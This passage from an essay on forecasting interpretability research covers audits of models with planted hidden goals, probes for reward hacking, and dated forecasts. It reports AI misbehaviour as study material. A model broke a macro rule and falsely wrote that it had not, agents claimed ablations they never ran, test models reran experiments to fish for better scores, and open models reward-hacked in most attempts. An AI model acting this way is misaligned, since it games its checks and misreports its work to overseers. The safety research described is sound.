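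Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept much of this. They call the 50-token rule arbitrary and recommend using the readings only to compare one test or condition with another. A reading of 20% doesn't mean that the model believes it is being tested 20% of the time. On the blackmail test, the method found less suspicion than the model expressed in writing, partly because the sample often missed the few sentences that expressed it. But even the descriptions of neighbouring tokens didn't mention the suspicion, which the researchers can't yet explain.

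They also note that one could ask the model afterwards whether the conversation was a test, but that it might work out the answer only when asked, and a deceptive model might lie. A simple probe would avoid both problems, and they don't claim to have shown that their method is better than a probe.

### From planted secrets to natural ones

The planted secret in Haiku 3.5 is probably easier for the tools to find than a natural one would be. The model was trained on many documents that named the biases and explained where they came from. When it added chocolate to a recipe, its training data already contained a phrase for that behaviour, which a method that outputs phrases could find. A habit that a model learns because training happened to reward it may have no name in the training data. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the related worry that a model with a backdoor may be unable to put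 the trigger into words, even when methods that examine its activations directly can detect it.

The agents also knew that the model was misaligned, since their task was to find the root cause. A real auditor has to decide whether a model is misaligned at all. To learn how often the tools lead to false accusations, researchers would also have to give the agents ordinary models, without telling them which is which.

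Some evidence comes from secrets that nobody planted. While checking Claude Mythos Preview before its release, Anthropic's researchers examined a training task in which the model was told not to use macros (short commands that stand for longer pieces of code). It used one anyway and added a line to its program saying it had used none. The descriptions of its activations mentioned a grader and treated the extra line as a way to mislead that grader, though the model's written output never mentioned one. The unexpected replies in Russian are stronger evidence, because the faulty training data turned up where the descriptions had suggested looking.

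In both cases, however, the odd behaviour was visible from the start, and the tool helped to explain it. An auditor looking for a hidden goal that has not yet affected the model's behaviour would not have that starting point. These are also the cases that researchers chose to publish, and readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing how often the descriptions didn't help.

So success on planted secrets should count as some evidence, mostly for problems that the model could describe in words and that already show in its behavior. Anthropic could test this more directly with its own past mistakes. It has early versions of Opus 4.6 that switch languages, and it knows why. An agent that had never heard of the case could investigate them alongside versions that don't have the fault, with no access to the training data. Each fault that engineers trace to its source by other means would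 add another test with a known answer that nobody planted.

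## Forecasts on record and how they have fared

People who rely on interpretability for safety want to know when better translations of neural networks' internals will arrive. Several companies, researchers and traders have given dates, but many of these are goals rather than predictions, and most have not yet passed.

### What makes a forecast testable

A testable forecast includes a grade of translation, a date, a probability and a judge. "We will soon understand neural networks" can't be proved false, because it leaves open what counts as understanding and who decides. A researcher could instead give a 30% probability that, by the end of 2027, AI agents with natural language autoencoders will find the root cause of the misbehaviour in eight out of ten models with planted goals, without seeing the training data. A government testing institute could be the judge. The rules for judging should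 also cover awkward cases, such as a success in which AI systems did most of the research.

Forecasts need an agreed judge because people sometimes claim success too early. A commenter on *EIS XIII*, a 2024 post by the AI researcher Stephen Casper, quotes a policy memo in which the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz stated that recent advances had "resolved" the black-box issue, though hardly anyone in the field would have agreed.

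Goals are different from predictions. Someone can sensibly set a goal they have only a one in five chance of reaching, so missing it doesn't show that they misjudged their chances. To assess their judgement, we need to know how likely they thought success was.

The usual way to score a probability p is the Brier score, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't:

Brier score = (p − outcome)²

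An 80% forecast scores (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if the event happens and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better, and answering 50% to everything scores 0.25.

Because the score squares the gap between forecast and outcome, forecasters get the best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Suppose a forecaster believes the chance is 70%. Stating 70% gives an expected score of 0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21. Exaggerating to 90% raises it to 0.7 × 0.01 + 0.3 × 0.81 = 0.25, which is worse because lower scores are better.

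### OpenAI's four-year goal

OpenAI's *Introducing Superalignment*, dated 5 July 2023, set a goal to "solve the core technical challenges of superintelligence alignment in four years". Superintelligence alignment means getting AI much smarter than people to follow human intent. The company promised a new team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, and 20% of the computing power it had secured by then.

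The plan was to build an automated researcher about as capable as a human one and have it do much of the remaining work. To check that this researcher was aligned, the team would automate the search for problematic behaviour and for problematic internals. OpenAI called the second search automated interpretability. The team would also train misaligned models on purpose and confirm that its methods caught the worst of them.

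Interpretability was therefore one check among several, and OpenAI could in principle have met the goal without fully explaining any model. A footnote defines success as including evidence and arguments that convince the machine learning and safety community. This identifies who would judge the result, although that community is large and often disagrees. OpenAI wrote that it was optimistic but not guaranteed to succeed. Nobody can calculate a Brier score for the forecast because OpenAI gave no probability.

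The four years end in July 2027, so the deadline has not yet passed. But OpenAI disbanded the team in May 2024, after both of its leaders had left. Other groups have since carried out parts of the plan. Anthropic, for example, has audited models with planted goals. These audits show that the checks OpenAI had in mind are possible in some cases, but they are far from enough to convince the whole community that the problem is solved.

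### A survey question about users

In its 2023 survey of AI researchers, the research group AI Impacts asked whether, for "typical state-of-the-art AI systems in 2028", it "will be possible for users to know the true reasons" for a particular choice. About a fifth of those who answered thought this more likely than not.

The same question appears as a poll in Manifold's *For typical SOTA AI systems in 2028, will it be possible for …*, with five answers from "very unlikely" (under 10%) to "very likely" (over 90%). An explanation counts as giving the true reasons if people can follow it and it accurately describes how the AI reached its decision, even if the decision was wrong.

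This requires users to learn what led to the choice, which takes more than a description of the model's state. Users must also be able to learn it, and most users of a commercial chatbot have no access to its activations. A commenter on the poll adds that if people depend on the AI's own account and can't verify it, the AI may understand itself well while people understand it poorly. On a strict reading of "know", a correct explanation that nobody can check would not be enough.

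The question is open until 2028, and a positive answer currently looks unlikely. Models' written reasoning often misstates why they gave an answer, and in the tests by Karvonen and colleagues, tools for reading activations did not help predict which changes to a prompt would alter a behaviour. It's also unclear who would decide the outcome, and forecasts can't be scored until someone does. Using the midpoint of the range, a respondent who ticked "unlikely (10–40%)" would get a Brier score of about 0.06 if the answer is no and 0.56 if it is yes.

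### Ten predictions about one paper

Stephen Casper's predictions are the best example of a scored forecast in this field. On 5 May 2024 he gave probabilities for ten things that Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders might do. The paper, on features in Claude 3 Sonnet, came out later that month. Casper judged that it did the first three and none of the others. The full list is on Manifold, under *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*.

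| Prediction | Probability | Happened | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| People judge whether the inputs that activate a feature make sense together | 99% | yes | 0.0001 |
| Researchers change hand-picked features and watch the effect | 95% | yes | 0.0025 |
| A hand-picked example shows a useful type of task | 80% | yes | 0.0400 |
| Fine-tuning through the autoencoder beats standard methods | 20% | no | 0.0400 |
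| A model loses unwanted abilities while the autoencoder is in place | 20% | no | 0.0400 |
| Researchers find and fix a harmful behaviour that was in the autoencoder's training data | 25% | no | 0.0625 |
| Researchers find and fix a new fault that was not in that data | 5% | no | 0.0025 |
| High reconstruction error reveals unusual inputs | 15% | no | 0.0225 |
| Researchers train a model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | no | 0.0100 |
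| Researchers make arbitrary edits that nobody chose to suit the features | 5% | no | 0.0025 |

The average is 0.022, which is very good. Someone who knew that exactly three of the ten would happen, but not which three, would have scored 0.21 by answering 30% every time. Casper may have been a little lucky, though. If his probabilities were exactly right and the ten outcomes were independent, there was about a 25% chance that everything he considered likely would happen and nothing else would.

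Casper also scored the paper. He gave it 1 − p points for each thing it did and subtracted p points for each thing it didn't do, for a total of −0.74. That total is the difference between the 3 things the paper did and the 3.74 he expected on average, which is the sum of his ten probabilities. He concluded that the paper had underperformed.

The total only weakly supports that conclusion. With these probabilities, the number of successes would typically vary by about 1 in either direction, so a shortfall of 0.74 is ordinary. Casper's stronger point is that the three successes were kinds of result that other researchers had already achieved, while most of the missing ones would have shown that autoencoders could do a practical job as well as other tools.

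Some of Casper's judgements were also disputable. A commenter asked why the paper's steering experiments didn't count as a practical task. Casper replied that they did count towards his third prediction, but that the researchers had not specified the edits in advance or compared autoencoders with other ways of changing a model's behaviour. This seems a fair reading of his predictions, though it would have been better for someone else to judge them.

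In the Manifold market, researchers had another year, until 26 May 2025, to achieve at least eight of the ten with a model roughly as good as Claude 3 Sonnet. The market's creator presumed that they had not, briefly invited objections, and settled it as NO on 2 June. Since the first three had already happened, the answer would still have been NO if researchers had achieved four more. But the result fits Google DeepMind's report that spring that simple probes beat its autoencoders at detecting harmful intent.

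### Reliable detection by 2027

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, set the field's best-known target in *The Urgency of Interpretability*, which Gülen (2025) dates to 24 April 2025. He wrote that Anthropic had a goal of getting to "interpretability can reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. The headline of Gülen's news report, *Anthropic wants to decode AI by 2027*, goes further than Amodei did, because "decode" suggests a complete account of a model. A good set of detectors could meet his goal even if most of the model remained unexplained.

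"By 2027" could mean by the start of the year, which is less than four weeks away, or by its end. "Most model problems" is harder to measure because nobody has a complete list of them. If interpretability detects 30 of the 40 problems that engineers know about, the detection rate is 75%, but it falls to 30% if the model has 60 more that nobody has noticed. Researchers can get a full count only of problems that were deliberately planted. "Reliably" would also need a limit on false alarms.

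Anthropic has not met the goal yet. Lindsey's update of 3 December 2026 says that the company's monitors based on translated activations are not reliable enough to be its main defence. Anthropic is therefore about to miss the deadline on the earlier reading of the date. On the later reading it has another year, and readers will probably still disagree then about whether it succeeded.

Amodei also wrote in the same essay that he would "bet strongly" that within 5–10 years, interpretability will be a sophisticated and reliable way to diagnose problems in even very advanced AI. He compares this to an MRI scan that would have a high probability of finding many kinds of issues, including tendencies to lie or seek power, vulnerability to jailbreaks, and the model's general strengths and weaknesses.

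This prediction runs from 2030 to 2035. Even the start of that range is more than two years after the latest date the 2027 goal could mean, so the goal was not his forecast. Amodei also thought that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" could arrive as soon as 2026 or 2027. By his estimates, such AI might well arrive before the means to examine it, which was his argument for working faster.

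### A complete account by 2028

Eric Ho, the chief executive of Goodfire, made a bolder prediction soon after Amodei's essay. In Sequoia Capital's interview *Mapping the Mind of a Neural Net*, he was asked whether and when people would confidently understand the features, circuits, patterns and weights of a neural network. "In 2028 we're gonna figure it all out," he answered, and told the interviewers to hold him to it.

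Of the dated statements here, Ho's 2028 prediction is the clearest forecast of a complete account. He gave no probability, but "hold me to this" suggests a high one. If he meant 90%, he will score 0.01 if he is right and 0.81 if he is wrong. He also didn't say what would count as a complete account.

Ho added that the answer might not be in terms of features and circuits, and might need a deeper account of a network's basic units. That part has held up quite well. When Sequoia Capital interviewed him, he described sparse autoencoders as a big step towards separating a network's concepts, but Goodfire has since turned much of its attention to weights and individual neurons. However, the language model that Goodfire decomposed had only four layers, and much of it remains unexplained. Two years is a short time to progress from that model to the ones people use.

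Other supporters of a complete account avoid dates. Leo Gao, whose next target is an interpretable GPT-1, sets no deadline in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. A sympathetic commenter on his essay suggests calling a line of research promising if ten years of effort, perhaps with a lot of help from AI, could produce results. That may be a sensible way to choose research, but forecasters couldn't score it before the mid-2030s.

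### Nanda's estimates and his list of problems

Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind used to believe that interpretability was a realistic path to highly reliable safeguards on powerful AI, but by 2025 he was publicly arguing against that view. Later that year, his team gave up on near-complete reverse-engineering. His views amount to rough forecasts, and they have become more pessimistic, but they can't be given a Brier score because he stated them as arguments, without dates or probabilities.

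Traders on Manifold's *By 2025, percent of 200 Concrete Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability solved?* (2023) estimated how many of the 200 open problems on his December 2022 list would have an answer by the start of 2025. When the market opened in July 2023, the public table of problems listed existing work on 12 of them. At the deadline it listed work on 29, or 14.5%, which the market's creator rounded down to 14%.

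The title refers to problems "solved", but under the rules a problem counted if the table listed any existing work on it. A problem could therefore count when someone had only started on it, and a solved problem could be missed if nobody updated the table. At the rate of those 17 months, about one problem a month, the remaining 171 would take more than 14 years, but that rate may mostly reflect how often people edited the table. Researchers also lost interest in some of the problems as their methods changed.

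### Markets on whether interpretability is solved

On Manifold, people trade with play money, and the price of a YES share is a rough estimate of the probability that the answer is yes. The estimate is better when many people trade and they agree on what would count as a yes.

The question with by far the most traders is Eliezer Yudkowsky's *By the end of 2026, will we have transparency into any useful …* on Manifold. It is about whether anyone will have found a useful pattern inside a large language model whose meaning would have been unfamiliar to AI and cognitive science in 2006. Yudkowsky decides the outcome, so he sold his shares to avoid a conflict of interest. The market's probability has been as high as 46%. It was 26% when 789 people had traded and had fallen to 11% by the time 802 had.

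Yudkowsky's rules exclude the experiment that made a language model place the Eiffel Tower in Rome, because early AI researchers could already write down that a tower is in a city. A map of places stored as coordinates wouldn't count either, and neither would a standard statistical method that a network had learned. Someone who hoped to do the research asked for an example of a behaviour whose explanation would count. Yudkowsky gave "Being able to talk like a person," and the questioner asked for something narrower.

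Traders have proposed several candidates. One was a finding that language models attach matching labels to a person and that person's attributes to track who lives where. Another trader replied that old-fashioned AI did the same with expressions such as "lives(Alice, Paris)". A second candidate was an optimisation method that simple transformers had learned on their own and that the researchers called novel, but those transformers worked on a statistical problem and were not language models.

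Later results don't obviously qualify either. Gurnee and colleagues found something like a mental workspace in Claude, but the theory behind that comparison predates 2006. With less than a month left, the question looks likely to resolve NO. If it does, a forecast of 11% would score about 0.01, and one of 46% would score 0.21.

Even a clear NO would be weak evidence of how much of a network people can translate. One trader wondered whether a language model might be built entirely from a dozen already familiar components. If so, researchers could explain the whole model without finding a new kind of pattern. A single strange and useful pattern would be enough for YES, even if the rest of the model remained unreadable.

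Manifold's market *What percentage of mechanistic interpretability is solved for GPT-2?* stood at 33% in April 2026, with eight traders. It stays open until the research community broadly agrees that GPT-2's internal workings are fully understood, and then settles as YES. The rules allow no partial result and set no deadline, so the market can never settle as NO.

The 33% is therefore neither the share of GPT-2 that researchers understand nor the probability that they will understand it by a particular year. A commenter pointed out the mismatch and suggested replacing the question. The standard is also inconsistent, since the introduction requires understanding "the majority" of the model's computations but the detailed criteria require understanding all of them.

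Questions with clearer rules tend to measure something else. In October 2024, the median forecast on Metaculus' *How many e-prints on AI Safety, Interpretability or Explainability will be published …* was about 7,000 papers for 2021 through 2026. The median on a companion Metaculus question, *How many e-prints on AI Safety, interpretability or explainability will be published …*, was about 14,400 for the ten years to February 2031. Papers are easy to count, but a field can publish thousands of them on a method that turns out not to work.

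The Manifold market *What is the largest annual revenue a single company will get via …* covers revenue from mechanistic interpretability in 2028. In September 2025, its prices implied a 64% chance that some company would earn at least $10 million. The market's creator will settle it in 2030 using a best estimate of that revenue. High revenue would mean that customers buy interpretability tools and perhaps find them useful, but not that the tools' explanations are faithful.

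### Anthropic's dated roadmap

Anthropic publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of safety goals with target dates, as part of its safety policy. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, quotes the policy as calling these goals "ambitious but achievable". Anthropic hopes public dates will help many departments coordinate.

The May 2026 version included interpretability in a broader goal called "Upholding Claude's Constitution", with a target date of 1 October 2026. The constitution sets out how Anthropic wants Claude to behave. Anthropic planned to assess systematically whether Claude's behaviour was in line with it, incorporating findings from interpretability research, and to check its methods on models it had deliberately misaligned.

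On 19 October, Anthropic reported that interpretability had become an important part of its assessments and that all recent system cards (the reports it publishes with new models) included interpretability evidence. It had also tested its arguments on misaligned models, though less extensively than intended. It then retired the goal "in its current form" while it considers which goals work best for alignment.

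So Anthropic met the interpretability part as written. But the company could meet that part by using any relevant finding from interpretability, and the methods did not have to detect a stated share of problems. None of the dated goals left on the public roadmap concerns reading a model's internals. One, due on 1 January 2027, is to keep and analyse comprehensive records of AI development inside the company, which is a different kind of monitoring. Anthropic redacts parts of the public version, so it may have an interpretability goal that it has not published.

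Another goal on the roadmap was more testable. Anthropic wanted an automated system that was better at finding holes in its safeguards than the hundreds of people in its bug bounty programme. It compared the two on 24 combinations of question and safeguard, and the automated system beat the best human submission in 23 and matched it in the other. Anthropic judged this result itself too, but the system was measured against people and could have lost. A similar goal for interpretability might be for auditors using its tools to find more planted faults than auditors who can only talk to the model.

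### Which grades arrived early or late

The statements look less alike once one sorts them by what they promised.

| Statement | Kind | What it would take | Due | Standing in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Casper's ten predictions | prediction | demonstrations and practical uses of features | May 2024 | resolved, average Brier score 0.022 |
| Casper's list, one year on | market | at least eight of the ten | May 2025 | resolved NO |
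| Nanda's 200 problems | market | existing work on each problem | January 2025 | resolved at 14% |
| Anthropic's roadmap | goal | use of interpretability in assessments | October 2026 | that part met, goal retired |
| Yudkowsky's question | market | one useful pattern of a new kind | end of 2026 | open |
| Amodei's goal | goal | reliable detection of most problems | start or end of 2027 | not met so far |
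| OpenAI's alignment goal | goal | a convincing solution, with interpretability as a check | July 2027 | open, team disbanded |
| AI Impacts question | survey | true reasons for a choice, available to users | 2028 | open |
| Ho's prediction | prediction | a complete account | 2028 | open |
| Amodei's "MRI" | prediction | reliable diagnosis of very advanced AI | 2030 to 2035 | open |

Casper was almost certain that researchers would demonstrate that features can be found, named and changed, and these demonstrations appeared within weeks. Proof that features do a job better than simpler tools came later than enthusiasts had hoped. Reliable detection is behind schedule, at least if Amodei's goal is read as having the earlier deadline. It is too soon to call a complete account of a network's internals late, because the only firm date for one is two years away.

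None of these statements gives a date for describing an internal state in free text, although the technique has advanced a great deal since 2025. Anthropic used it to trace Claude's unexpected replies in Russian to faulty training data. That resembles the discovery of a new fault, to which Casper gave only a 5% chance, but he was predicting the contents of one paper in 2024, and this discovery came from a different method two years later. Forecasting questions tied to sparse autoencoders could not capture this progress. A question about the result, such as whether researchers could find the cause of a fault, would have stayed useful longer than one about the tool.

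The record is too small to support a general rule about whether interpretability arrives earlier or later than people expect. Casper's ten predictions provide less evidence than ten independent ones would, because several of his unlikely items might have come true together if Anthropic had decided to compare autoencoders with other methods throughout its paper. Even if a forecaster gave 70% on every question and the questions were independent, it would take about 84 of them to tell with reasonable confidence whether the true rate was 70% or 60%. With that many, the share that come true would typically still be off by 5 percentage points through chance alone.

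OpenAI, Amodei and Ho all had reasons to name early dates. OpenAI's announcement was also a job advertisement, Amodei was urging companies and scientists to put more effort into the field, and Ho runs a company that sells interpretability. A missed date may therefore be better evidence of how people recruit and raise money than of how hard networks are to translate. Casper had the opposite incentive, because he was a critic who would look right if the paper disappointed him.

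More forecast dates will pass by the end of 2028, but the record won't improve much, because Yudkowsky's question is the only open statement about translation in the table with both a probability and a named judge.

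## What sets the pace, and can it be measured?

There are too few past forecasts to estimate from them when better translations will arrive. Another approach is to measure how fast the methods are improving and extrapolate. Forecasters already do this for AI capabilities. For example, Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, fits several kinds of curve to capability data, from a straight line to an exponential. This requires scores for old and new models on one scale. Interpretability has several partial measures but no such scale.

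### What the yardsticks measure

| Yardstick | A published result | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Share of neurons described | about 90% of neuron poles in Qwen3-32B | depends on what counts as one job |
| Variance explained | 0.6 to 0.8 for three Claude models | doesn't measure whether the descriptions are true |
| Share of behaviours traced | useful insight on about a quarter of prompts | researchers judge their own insight |
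| Success in audits | AI agents found a planted goal without the training data | covers very few models |

Variance explained is the easiest measure to extrapolate. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained natural language autoencoders, each tenfold increase in training steps added about the same amount to it. If that amount were 0.1, going from 0.7 to 0.9 would take a hundred times as many steps. But Bazzani and Mossing found that some descriptions became less informative while the reconstructions kept improving, so variance explained could keep rising after the translations had stopped getting better.

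The share of behaviours traced would be a better measure if researchers drew the prompts at random and had somebody else judge the explanations. But they would need about 1,250 prompts a year to have a good chance of detecting a rise from 25% to 30% between one year and the next. That is a lot of work when people still group the features by hand.

Audits come closest to measuring what safety researchers want to know, but their setup changes from one to the next. In Anthropic's first blind exercise, one group trained a hidden objective into a model, and four teams who didn't know the objective investigated the model using part of its training data. After an open-ended search, the teams learned of one of the model's 52 odd habits and had to explain its root cause. The 2026 audits used the same kind of secret, but the auditors were AI agents and some had no training data to search, so the two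 sets of results can't be used to plot a trend.

Repeating the same audit every year wouldn't work for long either, because the published answer ends up in the training data of later models. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already had to choose an auditor that didn't know about the work on their model.

### Why 1.7% and 90% don't make a trend

In 2023, OpenAI's automated project found about 1.7% of a language model's neurons interpretable. In 2026, Cammarata put the figure for Qwen3-32B at roughly 90%. A straight line through these two points rises by about 29 percentage points a year and reaches 100% in early 2027.

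The line is meaningless, because the model and the method both changed. The two published figures are opposite corners of a table:

| | Scoring method of 2023 | Audit of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Model studied in 2023 | 1.7% | ? |
| Qwen3-32B | ? | about 90% |

If the 2026 audit gave 80% for the older model, nearly all of the rise would come from the method. If it gave 5%, most of the rise would come from the newer model. Testing the two missing combinations of model and method would be useful and take little effort.

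The unit also changed, from whole neurons in the 2023 project to individual poles, positive or negative, in Cammarata's count. If 90% of poles have one main job and a neuron's two poles are independent, both have one main job in only 81% of neurons. Many of those neurons would still have a different job for each pole, and might have failed the 2023 test.

Even within the 2026 audit, the figure varies with depth in the network and with choices such as whether similar idioms in two languages count as one thing. When Cammarata considered only strong activations in some small samples, about 97% of what he examined was not an arbitrary mixture. The other well-known result from 2023, a median of 0 on a 14-point scale, can't be converted into a percentage.

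Cammarata's comparison of the old and improved versions of InceptionV1 is fairer, because the model size and training data stayed the same. But it compares two designs and doesn't measure how fast the field is moving.

### Agents that write and test descriptions

Shallow Review estimates that 100 to 200 people work on reverse engineering, which suggests that labour is scarce. AI agents could supply much more of it. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues built a pipeline that wrote descriptions of features for about $200 per million, but its language model only read passages. The agents in Goodfire's study of Qwen3.6-35B-A3B also ran their own experiments on the neurons.

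A rough calculation shows what this could cost. Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons with two poles each, or 917,504 poles. A gated neuron has three weights per residual stream dimension, so in a larger model with 8,192 dimensions, each neuron has 24,576 weights. A trillion feedforward weights would make about 41 million such neurons. The last column assumes an agent spends a dollar investigating each pole.

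| Model | Poles | Single reading, at $200 per million | Investigation, at $1 each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.9 million | about $180 | $0.9 million |
| Model with a trillion feedforward weights | 81 million | about $16,000 | $81 million |

A big company could therefore afford to describe every part of a large model, even if each description takes some investigation. Explaining how the parts work together could cost far more. The larger model has 89 times as many neurons as Llama but nearly 8,000 times as many pairs of neurons. Most pairs probably don't matter, but researchers would still have to find the ones that do.

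Checking the agents' work may limit progress more than paying for it does. *Automating Mechanistic Interpretability*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes agents that claimed to have run ablations (experiments that remove part of a network) when their code contained none. The speaker's system, MechEvalAgent, checks whether an agent followed its plan, whether its experiments give the same results when rerun, and whether its findings extend to new cases. The speaker argues that automation won't advance interpretability unless evaluation is at least partly automated too, and that nobody yet has the tools to evaluate the evaluators.

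Suppose experiments and writing take 80% of a project's time and checking takes 20%. If agents do the experiments and writing ten times faster, the project takes 0.08 + 0.20 = 0.28 of the original time, a speed-up of about 3.6. Infinitely fast agents would raise this only to 5. If the agents are ten times faster but their reports need twice as much checking as a person's, the speed-up is only about 2.1.

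*Prospects for Alignment Automation* draws a similar conclusion. It expects automated interpretability research to make progress because computers can verify some of the results, but warns that simple automation may help only with safety problems that have well-specified objectives. Minimizing reconstruction error is a well-specified objective, but finding out whether a model is hiding something is not, unless researchers have planted the answer.

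### How well AI does research in general

Evidence from other AI research gives some idea of how much help to expect. Staff from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent eleven weeks at Anthropic between August and October 2026, examining internal data and interviewing about fifteen employees. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concludes that the company is probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025.

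The main evidence is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the index has grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as it did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI caused perhaps 80% of the acceleration. On the central estimate, AI would then add about 0.7 times the old rate and everything else about 0.2. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

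Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. Even for capabilities, where there is a common index and inside access, the estimated pace depends heavily on which models one includes. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could see a single jump with Claude Mythos and no other change in the rate, a reading that the unreleased models make hard to defend. METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so the pace may also become harder to estimate.

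Research without people in charge looks much weaker. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test by Epoch AI in which two models had to invent a training method. Epoch AI compared their methods with a recent one that people had invented, in which a model learns from its own earlier mistakes. Neither model had seen the paper about that method, and each had 3,000 GPU-hours for experiments and no internet access. GPT-5.6 Sol's method achieved 35% of the human method's gain on a generous reading, but only 15% after the researchers allowed for slower training and excluded gains from outside the task. Claude Fable 5's method brought no improvement.

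Newer models that had probably seen the paper in training still failed to match it, and so did Fable 5 when the researchers gave it the text. The models therefore had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with one. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two in the title, met Epoch AI's standard for an employee on the group's own work tasks.

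These findings are compatible with METR's, because AI can greatly speed up a research team by doing the well-specified work while people choose the problems and judge the results. According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training without people, though Anthropic's researchers saw "signs of life".

The models failed in Epoch AI's test in a way that is particularly worrying for interpretability. Both reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced a better score, and Fable 5 described its reruns as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". If the random variation in a score has a standard deviation of 1 point, the best of ten runs will be about 1.5 points too high on average. Scores for descriptions of individual features vary a lot with the sample of text, as van der Ben and colleagues showed,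 so an agent would have plenty of noise to exploit. A simple precaution is to score the final description only once, on text that the agent has never seen.

### Larger models and unwritten reasoning

The networks change while the methods improve. inneratom-ai's measurements give a rough idea of how the amount to read grows with a network's size. In Gemma 3, a hundredfold increase in parameters came with a 20-fold increase in the neurons needed per token, or about 1.6 times for each doubling in size. For the other three model families, the figure was between 1.2 and 1.5. By this measure, the amount to read grows more slowly than the model.

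tsogt, in *A Mechanistic Explanation for Why You Should Do Automated Interpretabiltiy*, is more optimistic and argues that weaker models can interpret larger ones because different networks arrive at similar representations. If that is right, researchers could use a cheap, well-understood model to describe a more capable one. The evidence for shared representations is much better for broad categories than for details, however, and the weaker model may lack exactly the concepts that make the larger one more capable.

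Models can also now do more reasoning without writing it down. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words. He cites OpenAI's finding that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

A language model can carry out only a limited number of successive steps in one pass through its layers. To reason for longer, it has to write tokens and read them back, and people can read those tokens too. If an older model can do three steps per pass and a newer one can do six, a chain of 60 steps needs about 10 written results instead of 20, though real reasoning doesn't divide into such even steps. What the model writes may also differ from what it computes.

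This makes translation more urgent and harder to check. Researchers often compare a description of an activation with what the model writes later, as they did with the planned rhyme and the unexpected replies in Russian. As less of the reasoning appears in writing, they will have fewer chances to make such comparisons and will have to rely more on steering and planted secrets.

### Monitors for reward hacking

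Detecting a concept chosen in advance, the most modest grade of translation, already keeps up fairly well with new models. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) covers three of the most capable open models, Kimi K3, GLM 5.2 and Qwen 3.8 Max. Reward hacking means getting a high score without doing the intended task, for example by copying a memorised solution. Goodfire found it in 50–96% of attempts, depending on the model and the benchmark.

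The researchers found a direction for it by taking the difference between average activations on simple synthetic examples of code. To find out what the direction represents, they searched ordinary web text for passages that activate it strongly. One was about manufacturers designing computers to do well on speed tests, and another described a program that hid information in images to cheat at its task. This is good evidence that the direction covers more than the coding examples it came from.

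Goodfire's probes also caught cases that language models missed when reading the written reasoning, and the probes worked well on data outside their training set. Developers could use such a probe to stop a training run while a model is cheating, or to find badly designed tasks that reward cheating.

A large part of the appeal of probes is that they need little computation. A probe on a residual stream of 4,096 numbers needs about 8,000 multiplications and additions per token, because the model has already computed the activation. A separate judge model with 8 billion weights needs about 16 billion per token, or two million times as many. The difference matters for large investigations, such as one by Anthropic that involved 481 million transcripts.

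Progress at this grade is easier to measure than progress towards a complete account, because it can be tracked with detection rates and false-alarm rates. Overall accuracy would still be misleading, since a detector that flagged every attempt would be right 96% of the time in the worst case Goodfire found. The word "know" in the title is also too strong, because a probe can't distinguish a belief about cheating from the mere concept of it.

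### A fixed target and a moving one

A simple model shows how the two kinds of force combine. Let R be the gap today, meaning how many times larger the job is than what current methods can handle. Suppose the reach of the methods grows by a factor g each year and the job grows by a factor h. The methods catch up after t years, when gᵗ = R × hᵗ, so:

t = ln R / (ln g − ln h)

If h is as large as g or larger, they never catch up. A complete account of GPT-2 is a fixed target, with h = 1, because GPT-2 will not change, but an account of the most capable model of the day is a moving target. In the introduction to his 2025 interview with Neel Nanda, Wiblin suggests that picking up 90% of a model's concepts 90% of the time would be useful. That is 81% of all the occasions on which the model uses a concept. A target stated as a percentage can also move, because reaching it takes more work as models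 acquire more concepts.

Nobody has measured R, g or h for interpretability, so the numbers here are only illustrations. With a hundredfold gap and methods whose reach triples every year:

| Growth of the job per year | Years until the methods catch up |
|---|---|
| none | 4.2 |
| 1.5 times | 6.6 |
| 2 times | 11.4 |
| 2.5 times | 25 |
| 3 times or more | never |

The result depends much more on the two rates than on the size of the gap. If the gap were a thousandfold instead of a hundredfold, the estimate would rise from 11.4 years to 17. But if the job grew by 2.5 times a year instead of 2, it would rise to 25. To predict a date, it is therefore more useful to measure the same thing in the same way two years running than to determine exactly how much of a network people understand today.

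AI assistance can bring the date forward or push it back. Doubling the pace of growth turns a yearly factor of 2 into 4, and a factor of 3 into 9. In the 11.4-year case, doubling both paces halves the wait to 5.7 years. If only the methods speed up, the wait falls to 3.1 years, and if only the models do, the methods never catch up.

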